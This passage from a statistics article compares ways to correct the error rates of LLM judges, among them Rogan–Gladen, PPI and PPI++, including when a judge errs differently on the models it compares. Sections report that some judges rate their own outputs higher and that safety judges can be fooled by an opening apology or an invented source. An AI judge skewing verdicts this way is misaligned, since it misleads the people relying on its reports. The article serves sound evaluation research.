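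Finding the failures is a bigger problem. The evaluator can't choose responses by their true class until an expert has read them, and in the running example the pilot alone would need about 500 randomly chosen responses. The rule is more useful when a set of labelled responses already exists, or when failures are common.

The last row of the table shows that a random sample of 600 does as well as a carefully divided one. But with a random sample, the evaluator can also just count the failures in it, which gives an interval of ± 1.1 points, narrower than any in the table.

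### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from that count of expert labels and uses the judge to improve it. Let π_L be the failure rate that experts find in the labelled sample and p_L the rate at which the judge flags the same responses. Their difference estimates the judge's average error, and PPI subtracts it from the apparent rate in the full dataset:

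π̂ = p − (p_L − π_L).

PPI++, a refinement from the same year, adds a weight λ:

π̂ = π_L + λ(p − p_L).

The term in brackets shows whether the labelled sample contains a smaller or larger share of flagged responses than the full dataset. If the share is larger, the sample probably also contains too many failures, so the estimate moves down. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the experts' count, and with λ = 1 the formula is plain PPI. When judge verdicts are unlimited, the λ that gives the lowest variance is the share of failures among flagged responses minus the share among passed ones. In the running example that is 37% minus 0.3%, or about 0.36.

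A slightly unlucky sample shows how the methods differ. Suppose an expert labels 600 random responses from the running example and finds 12 failures, or 2%. The judge flags 10 of the 12 failures and 24 of the 588 acceptable responses, when about 18 of the latter would be typical. It flags 5.67% of the labelled sample, compared with 4.64% of the full dataset.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated failure rate |
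|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 12/600 | 2.0% |
| PPI++ | 2.0% + 0.29 × (4.64% − 5.67%) | 1.7% |
| PPI | 4.64% − (5.67% − 2.0%) | 1.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | (4.64% − 4.08%)/0.79 | 0.7% |

The Rogan–Gladen calculation uses the labels only to measure the error rates. The six extra false alarms lower the estimated specificity, so the calculation subtracts 4.08% instead of 3%. It does not use the 2% failure rate found in a random sample. PPI uses that rate but then adjusts it by the full 1.03-point difference between the two flag rates. PPI++ adjusts it by only 29% of that difference, because only 10 of the 34 flagged responses in this sample were failures.

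The predictive values give the same 1.7% as PPI++ when each flagged response in the full dataset counts as 10/34 of a failure and each passed response counts as 2/566 of a failure.

### Why Rogan–Gladen has the largest variance

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* turns this comparison into a theorem. It assumes that the labelled responses are a random sample and that the judge does better than chance. For large samples, the variances then have a fixed order:

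PPI++ with the best weight < PPI < Rogan–Gladen.

The three are equal only for a perfect judge. With pass or fail verdicts, PPI++ and two other estimators reach the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach. One of the two is maximum likelihood, applied to all the counts together. The other comes from the efficient influence function, a tool that statisticians use to find that minimum.

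With unlimited judge verdicts and m random labels, the variances are

- experts alone: π(1 − π)/m
- Rogan–Gladen: [(1 − π)Sp(1 − Sp) + π·Se(1 − Se)] / (mJ²)
- PPI++: {π(1 − π) − [π(1 − π)J]² / [p(1 − p)]} / m.

The PPI++ formula does not divide by J². A weak judge only makes the subtracted term small, so the variance approaches that of using experts alone and never exceeds it.

Multiplying each variance by m gives a variance per label, which doesn't depend on the size of the sample. For the running example, with plain PPI added, the results are:

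| Method | Variance per label | 95% interval with 600 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 0.0196 | ± 1.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.0462 | ± 1.7 points |
| PPI | 0.0317 | ± 1.4 points |
| PPI++ | 0.0138 | ± 0.9 points |

Even with unlimited verdicts from a judge whose J is 0.82, the Rogan–Gladen correction needs more than twice as many expert labels as using expert labels alone for the same precision. Plain PPI is also worse than expert labels alone, because it beats them only when the best weight on the judge's verdicts is above one half, and here it is 0.36. PPI++ needs about 30% fewer labels than using expert labels alone, a useful but modest saving for a judge this accurate.

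The results change as failures become more common. The next table shows how many random labels each method needs to match 100 labels from experts alone, again for the example judge with unlimited verdicts.

| True rate | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,350 | 2,930 | 98 |
| 2% | 236 | 162 | 70 |
| 10% | 64 | 47 | 39 |
| 50% | 47 | 35 | 32 |

At failure rates of 10% and above, all three methods save labels and the choice between them matters less. None of them helps at 0.1%, because the example judge raises about 35 false alarms for every failure it catches, so its verdicts provide little information about how many failures there are. The large-sample formulas are also optimistic at that rate, since 600 random labels would contain no failures more than half the time.

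A stricter judge can help more than a better formula. At a true rate of 2%, the threshold considered earlier, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.8%, lowers the Rogan–Gladen variance per label from 0.0462 to 0.0189, just below the variance with experts alone. It lowers the PPI++ variance to 0.0096, which requires about half as many labels as using experts alone.

### When a corrected judge beats experts alone

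Lee and colleagues worked out the condition for this themselves. With unlimited verdicts and random labels, the corrected judge has the lower variance when

π(1 − π)J² ≥ (1 − π)Sp(1 − Sp) + π·Se(1 − Se).

For the example judge, this holds when the true rate is between 5.4% and 80%. If sensitivity and specificity have the same value q, the condition simplifies to

π(1 − π) ≥ q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)².

At q = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.0586. A judge that is right 95% of the time on both classes therefore does worse than experts alone when the true rate is below 6.3% or above 93.7%.

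| Sensitivity and specificity | Lowest true rate at which the corrected judge wins |
|---|---|
| 85% | never |
| 90% | 16.9% |
| 95% | 6.3% |
| 99% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% |

The condition also implies that when failures are rarer than the judge's false-alarm rate, as is true of many harms, the Rogan–Gladen correction with random labels can't beat experts alone, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

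Current judges can fail the condition even at a true rate of 50%, where it is easiest to meet and requires a q of about 0.854. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges against it, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, using Chatbot Arena comparisons that involved Alpaca-13B. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone at any win rate, although the stronger judges came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, GPT-4.1 mini met the condition for a range of win rates.

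Lee and colleagues expect better judges to reach the favourable region. That may not happen on preference votes, because people often disagree about which answer is better. In the MT-Bench study described earlier, two people agreed little more than 80% of the time. A judge is unlikely to predict an individual's vote 85% of the time if another person can't. Judges could be more accurate on questions with clearer answers, such as whether a response contains working instructions for a weapon.

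### Intervals that cover almost everything

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* tested its theory in simulations with 2,000 responses, of which experts had labelled 1%, 5% or 10%. The true rate ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judges were weak, with sensitivities and specificities of 60% to 80%. All the corrected intervals had coverage close to or above the intended 90%. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ ones.

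The Rogan–Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased when experts had labelled only 20 responses (1%). The rarer class may have about three of those labels, and in such samples the estimated error rate for that class was typically off by 0.3.

The paper then used more recent Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each pairing had 414 to 494 votes. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a random 10% of the votes provided the labels. The results below are for 90% intervals over 1,000 random splits.

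| Method | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 | 100% |
| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 | slightly above 90% |
| PPI++, maximum likelihood, efficient influence function | 0.27 to 0.30 | close to 90% |

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so an interval 0.96 wide rules out almost no values. The raw judge's intervals were not a reliable alternative. They never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and pairing, and nearly always did in one where the judge's errors happened to cancel.

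This was a hard test for any correction because the judges had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46, estimated from 41 to 49 labels. Lee and colleagues' intervals on Chatbot Arena were much narrower, probably because their six models differed far more in quality, which makes the better answer easier to recognise.

The test is also less favourable to PPI++ than it looks, because it omits the simplest alternative, which is to use the expert votes alone. With 41 to 49 randomly sampled votes and a win rate near 50%, the standard formula gives a 90% interval 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the best methods' intervals. In theory PPI++ should never do worse than experts alone, so the difference may come from how the paper constructed its intervals or from the small samples. Either way, the judges did not measurably narrow the interval, and the evaluator could have saved the cost of running them.

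### Labels with a different failure rate

Lee and colleagues answer that their estimator remains unbiased when the labelled set and the full dataset have different true rates. They consider such differences normal, since experts label a fixed set in advance while new responses keep arriving. In their simulation, the true accuracy was 50% and the accuracy in the labelled set varied from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimates they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed close to the true accuracy. At a labelled accuracy of 25%, for example, their formulas imply an estimate of 40% from PPI and 32% from predictive values.

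Each method estimates a quantity on the labelled set and applies it to the full dataset, so it fails when that quantity differs between the two. The last column of the table extends the earlier label-shift example, in which 20% of the labelled responses are failures but the true rate in the full dataset is 2%.

| Method | What must stay the same | Estimate when the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
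| Experts alone | The true failure rate | 20.0% |
| PPI | The judge's average error, p − π | 5.2% |
| Predictive values, or PPI++ with the best weight | The share of failures among flagged and among passed responses | 7.6% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 2.0% |

The uncorrected rate of 4.6% is closer to the truth than either PPI estimate. PPI++ does worse than plain PPI here because it relies more on the failure rate in the labelled set. Relying on that rate makes PPI++ efficient when the labelled set is a random sample. The Rogan–Gladen estimate ignores the rate, so it uses random labels less efficiently but avoids a large error when the sample isn't random.

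The theorem about variances does not contradict this, because it covers only random labels, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* leaves shifts between the two datasets to future work. The paper's plain-language summary for ICML describes the calibration approach as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of labels. Landesberg and Narayan's test of labelled sets with the wrong balance, described earlier, also supports Lee and colleagues.

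Lee and colleagues' simulation can't show whether real judges keep the same error rates, because it fixed those rates in advance. Lee and colleagues suggest that if a judge's errors depend on something observable, such as response length, evaluators can group responses by it, measure the judge's error rates within each group, correct each group's reported rate, and average the results in proportion to group size. For the earlier judge that raised more false alarms on sensitive subjects, this would keep the estimate right when those subjects became more common. But if only 40 of the labelled acceptable responses are on sensitive subjects, the evaluator knows the false-alarm rate for that group only to within about ten percentage points.

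### Matching the method to the labels

If an expert has labelled a random sample of the responses under study, PPI++ is the better choice. Maximum likelihood and predictive values are equally good in large samples, and predictive values are the easiest to explain. The Rogan–Gladen correction has no advantage here, because the labels already come from a set with the right failure rate. The evaluator should also report the estimate from the expert labels alone, so that readers can see how much the judge contributed.

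Evaluators who can still choose which responses to label can estimate the failure rate more precisely by using the judge's verdicts to select them than by sampling at random. In the running example, an expert could label 177 flagged responses and 423 passed ones, chosen at random within each group. Weighting the share of failures in each group by the group's size gives an interval of about ± 0.6 points, compared with ± 0.9 for PPI++ with 600 random labels. The ± 0.6 is approximate because it depends on the one or two missed failures that 423 passed responses would contain. Predictive values remain valid under this design because every label still comes from the dataset under study. Sensitivity and specificity counted directly from the labels would suffer from verification bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* outlines a more general estimator that allows the chance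 of labelling to depend on the verdict.

The Rogan–Gladen correction suits labelled sets with extra failures selected by their true label, and it can reuse labels from earlier datasets. Suppose an evaluator already has labels for 200 failures and 4,000 acceptable responses. These labels and 10,000 judge verdicts on a new dataset give an interval of about ± 0.8 points with no new labels. PPI++ would need roughly 800 new labels from each new dataset to match that precision. The old labels can replace new ones only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed, and the best way to check is to label a small random sample of the new responses.

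The same reasoning applies to labels collected on one model's responses and reused for another's. Fiedler points out that PPI++ does not allow this, because it requires labels on responses from the model being evaluated.

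## 2026: comparing models when the judge errs differently on each

Evaluators often use a judge to compare two models, for example to decide whether a new version is safer than the last. If the judge errs at the same rates on both models, the measured difference between them is too small but in the right direction. If the rates differ, its verdicts can show a gap between two equally safe models, or make the more harmful model look safer. Fiedler found in 2026 that correcting both models with the same error rates can make such a mistake worse.

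### Equal error rates shrink the difference

Epidemiologists have studied this problem at least since 1954, when Irwin Bross published a paper on misclassification in two-by-two tables. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on models A and B, subtracting one apparent rate from the other cancels the false-alarm rate and leaves the true difference multiplied by J, as noted earlier:

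p_B − p_A = J·(π_B − π_A).

If a judge does better than chance, the apparent difference has the right sign but is smaller than the true difference. Gullen and colleagues found this comforting, because an investigator who ignores the errors will not exaggerate the difference.

Misclassification reduces statistical power. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* calculates the loss for a trial with 2,512 participants, in which software searched medical records for discussions about the goals of care. With perfect classification, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 percentage points. With sensitivity and specificity both at 80%, the difference had to be almost 10 points for the trial to have the same chance of detecting it.

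Ratios shrink too, unless specificity is perfect. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, give the example of a drug that helps 80% of patients and a placebo that helps 40%. With perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 95%, the apparent ratio is 1.88 instead of 2. The ratio shrinks much more when the outcome is rare, so halving the failure rate from 2% to 1% in the running example lowered the apparent rate by less than a fifth.

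### Unequal error rates can create or reverse one

Epidemiologists call misclassification *differential* when sensitivity or specificity differs between the groups being compared. The usual examples involve people whose knowledge biases the data they give or collect. *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel*, a review of pesticide studies for the European Food Safety Authority, describes interviewers who know which participants were exposed and question them about illness more persistently.

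With separate error rates for each model, the apparent difference has three parts:

p_B − p_A = J_A·(π_B − π_A) + π_B·(Se_B − Se_A) + (1 − π_B)·(Sp_A − Sp_B).

The first term is the true difference between the models, multiplied by J. The difference in the judge's sensitivity is weighted by the failure rate, and the difference in its specificity is weighted by one minus the failure rate. When failures are rare, a difference in false positive rates therefore carries over almost in full to the measured difference between the models. Goldberg (1975) reached a similar conclusion for medical screening in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, attributing most of the bias in two-group comparisons to false positive rates, particularly the difference between them.

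Suppose models A and B both fail 5% of the time. The judge catches 85% of the failures of each, but its specificity is 98% on A and 95% on B, perhaps because B writes in a style that resembles harmful text. The apparent rates are

- A: 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.15%
- B: 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.0%.

With 10,000 responses from each model, the gap is 2.9 ± 0.7 points, so the evaluator would confidently conclude that B is more harmful.

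Now suppose the evaluator corrects both rates, using a validation sample that contains equal numbers of acceptable responses from A and B. The pooled specificity is 96.5%, which makes J 0.815, and the corrected rates are

- A: (0.0615 − 0.035) / 0.815 = 3.3%
- B: (0.0900 − 0.035) / 0.815 = 6.7%.

The false gap has grown from 2.9 to 3.5 points. When the correction uses the same error rates for both models, the specificity cancels and the corrected difference is (p_B − p_A)/J. A shared correction therefore enlarges every gap, real or not, and never changes which model looks worse.

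The judge's flag rates can rank the models in the wrong order. If B's true failure rate were 1.5%, less than a third of A's, the judge would still flag 6.2% of B's responses, slightly more than the 6.15% it flags for A. Lee and colleagues warn that reported improvements may reflect judge errors instead of real gains, and in this example judge errors would hide a real gain.

Ignaz Semmelweis's nineteenth-century comparison of death rates from childbed fever has the same weakness. He used all deaths on a maternity ward as a stand-in for deaths from the fever, so deaths from other causes were false positives. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* recalculates an 8.0-point fall in his mortality figures under various assumptions about specificity. The results range from a fall of 8.9 points to a rise of 1.0, and they differ much from the original figure only when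 specificity is assumed to change between the two periods. Semmelweis gave no evidence of such a change, but his comparison depends heavily on specificity staying the same.

### Reusing one model's labels for another

An evaluator who has labelled the responses of an old model will want to reuse those labels when a new model arrives. If the evaluator corrects model A's failure rate with error rates measured on model B, the result is wrong by

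[π_A·(Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − π_A)·(Sp_A − Sp_B)] / J_B.

Fiedler derives the equivalent formula for accuracy. The division by J means that a weak judge makes any mismatch more harmful.

Fiedler first simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by five points. The judge's J was 0.3 on one model and between 0.3 and 0.6 on the other. The shared correction became more biased as the difference in J grew. At the largest difference, the corrected gap was further from the truth than the raw one, and its intervals contained the true value less often.

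In another set of simulations, Fiedler fixed the difference in J at only 0.05 and varied the judge's overall quality. The shared correction's intervals missed the true gap between the models too often, even at moderate values of J. Correcting each model separately removed much of the bias but gave noisy estimates. PPI++, which used labels from both models, kept coverage close to 95% throughout.

These simulations probably favored the shared correction. Fiedler set sensitivity equal to specificity, so both changed by the same amount from one model to the other. By the formula above, the two mismatches then partly cancel. They cancel completely at a failure rate of 50% but hardly at all at 2%.

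### Biology answers with the wrong winner

Fiedler then tested real judges on MMLU-Pro exam questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had answered the questions with written reasoning. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw the reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. The true labels came from the answer key. A random third of the questions formed the labelled set, and the rest formed the test set.

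The shared correction used labels for Qwen 2.5 only, as if it were the old model and Gemma 3 the new one. PPI++ used either the same total number of labels, divided between the models, or twice as many. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points with 95% intervals, so a positive number means Gemma 3 failed less often.

| Method | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 |
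|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
| Shared correction | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
| Separate corrections | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) |
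| PPI++, same number of labels | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | +13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | −0.4 (−4.4 to 3.7) |

In biology, both judges picked the wrong winner, and the shared correction increased their error. False alarms caused this. Mistral Large wrongly flagged 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen 2.5's. The shared correction then enlarged the raw gap of −12.7 points by dividing it by Qwen 2.5's J of 0.38. It put Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%, but the true figure was 77%. The bias formula accounts for about 46 points of this 52-point error.

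Correcting each model separately avoided a confident mistake, but the intervals were about 100 points wide because J for Gemma 3 was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other. PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated the lead, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. When a judge is this weak, PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts little weight and mostly returns the accuracy in the labelled set. Gemma 3 probably did better by chance on the labelled third of the questions than on the rest. If so, the judges were too weak to correct for that difference.

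Using PPI++ with another model's labels would not help. Fiedler shows that the estimate is then unbiased only if the weight is 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

### A near-tie in mathematics

The mathematics result is more worrying, because nothing looked badly wrong beforehand. The judges had a J between 0.40 and 0.67, and for both judges the interval for the difference in J between the two models included zero. The models were practically tied, yet the raw verdicts and the shared correction both put Qwen 2.5 ahead, with intervals that excluded a tie.

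Fiedler proposes the difference in J between models as a warning sign and says that an interval containing zero is necessary, but not sufficient, for sharing labels. The check seems weaker than that suggests, because J can be equal while the error rates differ. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97% on one model, and 87% and 95% on another. J is 0.82 for both. If both models fail 2% of the time, the judge reports failure rates of 4.6% and 6.6%, respectively.

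In mathematics, comparing the error rates separately would have revealed the mismatch. Mistral Large wrongly flagged 11% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 5% of Qwen 2.5's, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. In engineering, which Fiedler reports in an appendix, the same judge caught 64% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen 2.5's. That difference was also clear, although the interval for the difference in J again included zero. The shared correction gave Gemma 3 a lead of 20.8 points, when the true lead was 1.2. In both subjects, the mismatch was on the more common kind of answer, where it distorts the comparison most.

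Fiedler's appendix also covers law, which makes eight combinations of subject and judge.

| Method | Intervals that contained the true difference, out of 8 | Width of the intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 2 | 6 to 10 points |
| Shared correction | 2 | 10 to 45 points |
| Separate corrections | 8 | 16 to 116 points |
| PPI++, same number of labels | 7 | 14 to 19 points |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | 6 | 8 to 11 points |

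The eight cases share models and questions, so the counts are only a rough guide. The two successes for raw verdicts were also lucky. In law, Mistral Large overstated the accuracy of both models by 39 points, so the errors cancelled out and its estimate of Gemma 3's lead, 2.5 points, was almost exactly right.

### The same models under different prompts

Unequal errors can also distort a comparison between two prompts. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* compared how often six models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists under different prompts. Its scorer usually agreed with the reference labels, which came from a language model acting as a second rater. But across six prompts, with 48 labelled responses each, the scorer's false-alarm rate ranged from 1 in 38 after a mild cue to 7 in 21 in the models' spontaneous answers.

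To check how this affected the comparisons, the second rater labeled the same 300 combinations of model and question under four prompts. When a prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, the scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims than under a neutral prompt. The second rater found 2.3 points more, with an interval that included zero. For another pair of prompts, the scorer and the second rater found almost identical differences of −16.3 and −16.7 points. A scorer that is good enough for one comparison can therefore be misleading for another in the same study.

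Correcting each model separately did not help much. For a third pair, the correction mentioned earlier changed the scorer's difference between the models from 11.3 points to 3.2. The second rater's difference was 7.0 points, so the gap between scorer and rater only shrank from 4.3 points to 3.8.

### Why a judge errs more on one model

Researchers have paid most attention to whether judges favour their own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), twelve models judged whether responses met specific criteria. For two of the benchmarks, a program could check the answers. Pombal and colleagues calculated each judge's miss rate, which is the share of failed criteria that it marked as met. They then divided each judge's miss rate on its own responses by its average miss rate on responses from unrelated models.

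On a programming benchmark, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B. A ratio of 20 is possible only if GPT-5 missed no more than 5% of the failures of unrelated models. The high ratios may arise partly because a strong programmer's bugs are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared responses of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in the groups where it had enough failures, and GPT-oss-120B's fell to about 1 in the hardest group. On a test of following simple instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

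A judge's favouritism towards itself distorts a comparison by fewer percentage points when the harm is rare. If a judge misses 15% of another model's failures and 30% of its own, and both models fail 5% of the time, its own apparent failure rate will be 0.75 points lower than the other model's. If both fail 40% of the time, the gap is 6 points. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5, when judging itself on the medical benchmark HealthBench, raised its own score by more than 4 points out of 100, measured against the majority vote of five other judges.

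Judges also favour related models, at least modestly. The child-safety benchmark *CAREBench* (2026) analysed 7,489 verdicts and found that judges were less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family, after allowing for each judge's strictness and each model's overall failure rate. This analysis can't distinguish between judges missing more of their relatives' real failures and raising fewer false alarms about them.

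But evaluators can't assume which models a judge will favour. Of 20 judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own output, nine disfavoured it and three did neither. In Fiedler's biology results, Gemma 4 wrongly flagged 25% of the correct answers from Gemma 3, a model in its own family, but only 2.5% of those from Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large, an unrelated judge, wrongly flagged the same share of Gemma 3's correct answers, so the cause was probably how Gemma 3 wrote out its reasoning.

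Hiding the model's name barely reduces judges' bias toward their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. The judges seem to favor text that resembles their own, whether or not its source is hidden. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias without eliminating it.

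Differences in style can also make a judge err at different rates on unrelated models. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) edited responses to include features that often accompany safe answers, such as an opening apology or a made-up authoritative source, and concluded that safety judges are not robust to them. If one model apologises before giving harmful instructions and another doesn't, a judge with this weakness will miss more of the first model's failures.

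The evidence on response length is mixed. Landesberg and Narayan improved their rankings by accounting for length, as described earlier. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) paired harmful requests with either a short refusal or a padded one, and its judge gave both the safest rating. But refusals are easy to recognise, so that test doesn't show how length affects verdicts on borderline responses.

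### Small tests miss differences that matter

An evaluator can label some responses from each model and test whether the judge's error rates are equal. But with a small labelled set, the test will usually find no significant difference, so it can miss a real one. In *Validating the Comparison*, the observed false-alarm rates ranged from 3% to 33% across six prompts, yet a test of whether the rates were equal was not significant (p = 0.105). The paper estimates that detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 30% takes about 292 acceptable responses per prompt.

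When failures are rare, smaller differences in the judge's specificity are enough to mislead. Specificity was 98% on model A and 95% on model B, and a test with 100 labelled acceptable responses per model would detect that difference only about one time in five. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 580 per model. Distinguishing 97% from 96%, a difference that would shift the comparison by about one percentage point, would require roughly 5,300 per model.

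The check by Landesberg and Narayan described earlier, with at most 200 labels per model, can therefore catch large failures but can't show that a gap of two or three points is real. An evaluator reporting such a gap should put an interval around the difference between the judge's error rates on the two models and see whether the largest plausible difference could explain the gap.

### What the remedies cost

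The surest remedy is to label responses from every model in the comparison, which the group-by-group correction of Edwards and colleagues also requires. Fiedler points out that evaluators lose much of the saving from shared labels anyway when they check whether sharing is justified.

The table is for models A and B again, which both fail 5% of the time, with 10,000 judge verdicts on each. For the corrections that use error rates, each labelled set contains 200 failures and 400 acceptable responses.

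| Method | Expert labels | Estimated gap, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 0 | 2.9 ± 0.7 points |
| Shared error rates | 600 | 3.5 ± 0.9 points |
| Separate error rates | 1,200 | 0 ± 3.1 points |
| Random expert labels alone | 1,200 | 0 ± 2.5 points |
| PPI++ with random labels | 1,200 | 0 ± 1.8 points |
| Expert check of 300 flagged responses per model | 600 | 0 ± 0.9 points |

Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model is the least precise of the methods that give the right answer. Finding 200 failures per model would also mean reading about 4,000 random responses from each, a search that PPI++ does not require.

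Checking flagged responses, as described earlier, takes the least work and removes the false alarms that caused the false gap. It assumes that the judge misses the same share of both models' failures, which is fairly safe when failures are rare. If the judge caught 85% of A's failures and 75% of B's, the estimated gap would be wrong by 0.6 percentage points. The method is less suitable when failures are common, or when the judge comes from the same family as one of the models and may miss more of that model's failures.

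Giving both models the same prompts also reduces sampling noise in the comparison, because some prompts are hard for every model and failures tend to coincide. If half of each model's failures fell on the same prompts, labelling both responses to 600 prompts would narrow the expert-only interval from ± 2.5 to ± 1.8 points. Fiedler recommends keeping such pairs together when calculating a bootstrap interval. *Validating the Comparison* used pairs in this way, but its two raters had to supply 2,400 labels, and the judge's labels add no information once a trusted rater has labelled every response in a comparison.

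Correcting within groups of similar responses, as Lee and colleagues suggest, can reduce the number of labels needed if the evaluator knows why the errors differ. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of short acceptable responses and 6% of long ones, whichever model wrote them. If 20% of A's responses are long and 80% of B's are, the specificities are 98% and 95%, as in the example. The evaluator can then pool labels from both models and correct short and long responses separately. With 600 labels divided equally between short and long responses, the estimated gap is 0 ± 2.7 points, which is slightly more precise than estimating separate error rates for each model with 1,200 labels. But if B's long responses also contain more medical advice, and the judge wrongly flags responses with medical advice more often, grouping by length will leave part of the false gap.

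## 2026: what happened when published studies corrected their judges

Most evaluators still report a judge's raw rate, but in 2026 several groups corrected it using a few hundred expert labels or fewer. Some corrections cut the rate by more than half and gave fairly narrow intervals. Others gave negative rates or intervals that reached 100%, usually because a key error rate was estimated from very few labels or from responses unlike those under study.

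### Police logs: fewer cases overall, more clear ones

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, estimated how often UK police deal with people in four kinds of difficulty. They split 2,977 incident logs into 3,850 segments. A small Llama model, fine-tuned for the task, classified each segment five times, and the researchers checked 250 segments by hand.

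| Indicator | Any evidence, raw | Any evidence, corrected | Strong evidence, raw | Strong evidence, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% (19.4% to 26.7%) | 12.1% | 17.1% (15.1% to 19.3%) |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% (3.7% to 6.5%) | 3.0% | 1.6% (0.9% to 2.4%) |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% (6.3% to 10.3%) | 1.2% | 2.0% (1.2% to 3.0%) |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% (2.1% to 4.0%) | 1.6% | 2.0% (1.6% to 2.7%) |

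Correction lowered all the rates for any evidence, because the model had read too much into weak signs. For example, it flagged people staying in a hotel or hospital as homeless. The rates for strong evidence rose for three of the four indicators. For mental ill health, the reviewers upgraded 16 of the 62 segments that the model had marked as uncertain. The intervals for rare categories are wide relative to the rates. For strong evidence of alcohol dependence, the upper limit is two and a half times the lower one.

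Relins and Birks used predictive values instead of sensitivity and specificity. They calculated how often the reviewers changed each of the model's labels, applied those shares to all the segments, and repeated this on 10,000 bootstrap samples of the reviewed segments. For homelessness, the reviewers found no misses among 171 segments the model had cleared, so every bootstrap sample also had none. By the rule of three, the miss rate could be as high as 1.8%, which would add about 1.6 points to the corrected rate of 2.9%, so the published upper limit of 4.0% is probably too low.

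The researchers did not use the police force's own drug flags in place of expert labels, because the flags seemed unreliable. Control room staff had flagged 34 incidents for drugs, but the model found strong evidence in only 7 of them and no evidence in 11. When the researchers read a selection of logs, many flags seemed to match nothing in the text.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used an even simpler correction, which multiplies the raw rate by the judge's precision and ignores misses. This lowered the average vulnerability of 150 models from 52.8% to 27.8%, with an interval from 23.0% to 32.4%. Ignoring misses introduced little error because the judge made few. But precision ranged from 1% to 89% across the 25 data recipes used to train the models, and each of these figures was based on few flagged responses. The corrected average is usable,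 but applying the average precision to each recipe would make comparisons between recipes misleading.

### A strict panel and intervals up to 100%

For the AuAu benchmark, Einwiller and colleagues tested 17 models for authoritarian leanings. In one part, the models discussed statements from psychological questionnaires, and a panel of three language models judged the answers. An answer counted as authoritarian only if all three judges agreed that it was. On 200 labelled answers, the panel had a sensitivity of 38% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, which gives a J of 0.35.

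The table shows the corrected rates for five models and the raw rates they imply.

| Model | Implied raw rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
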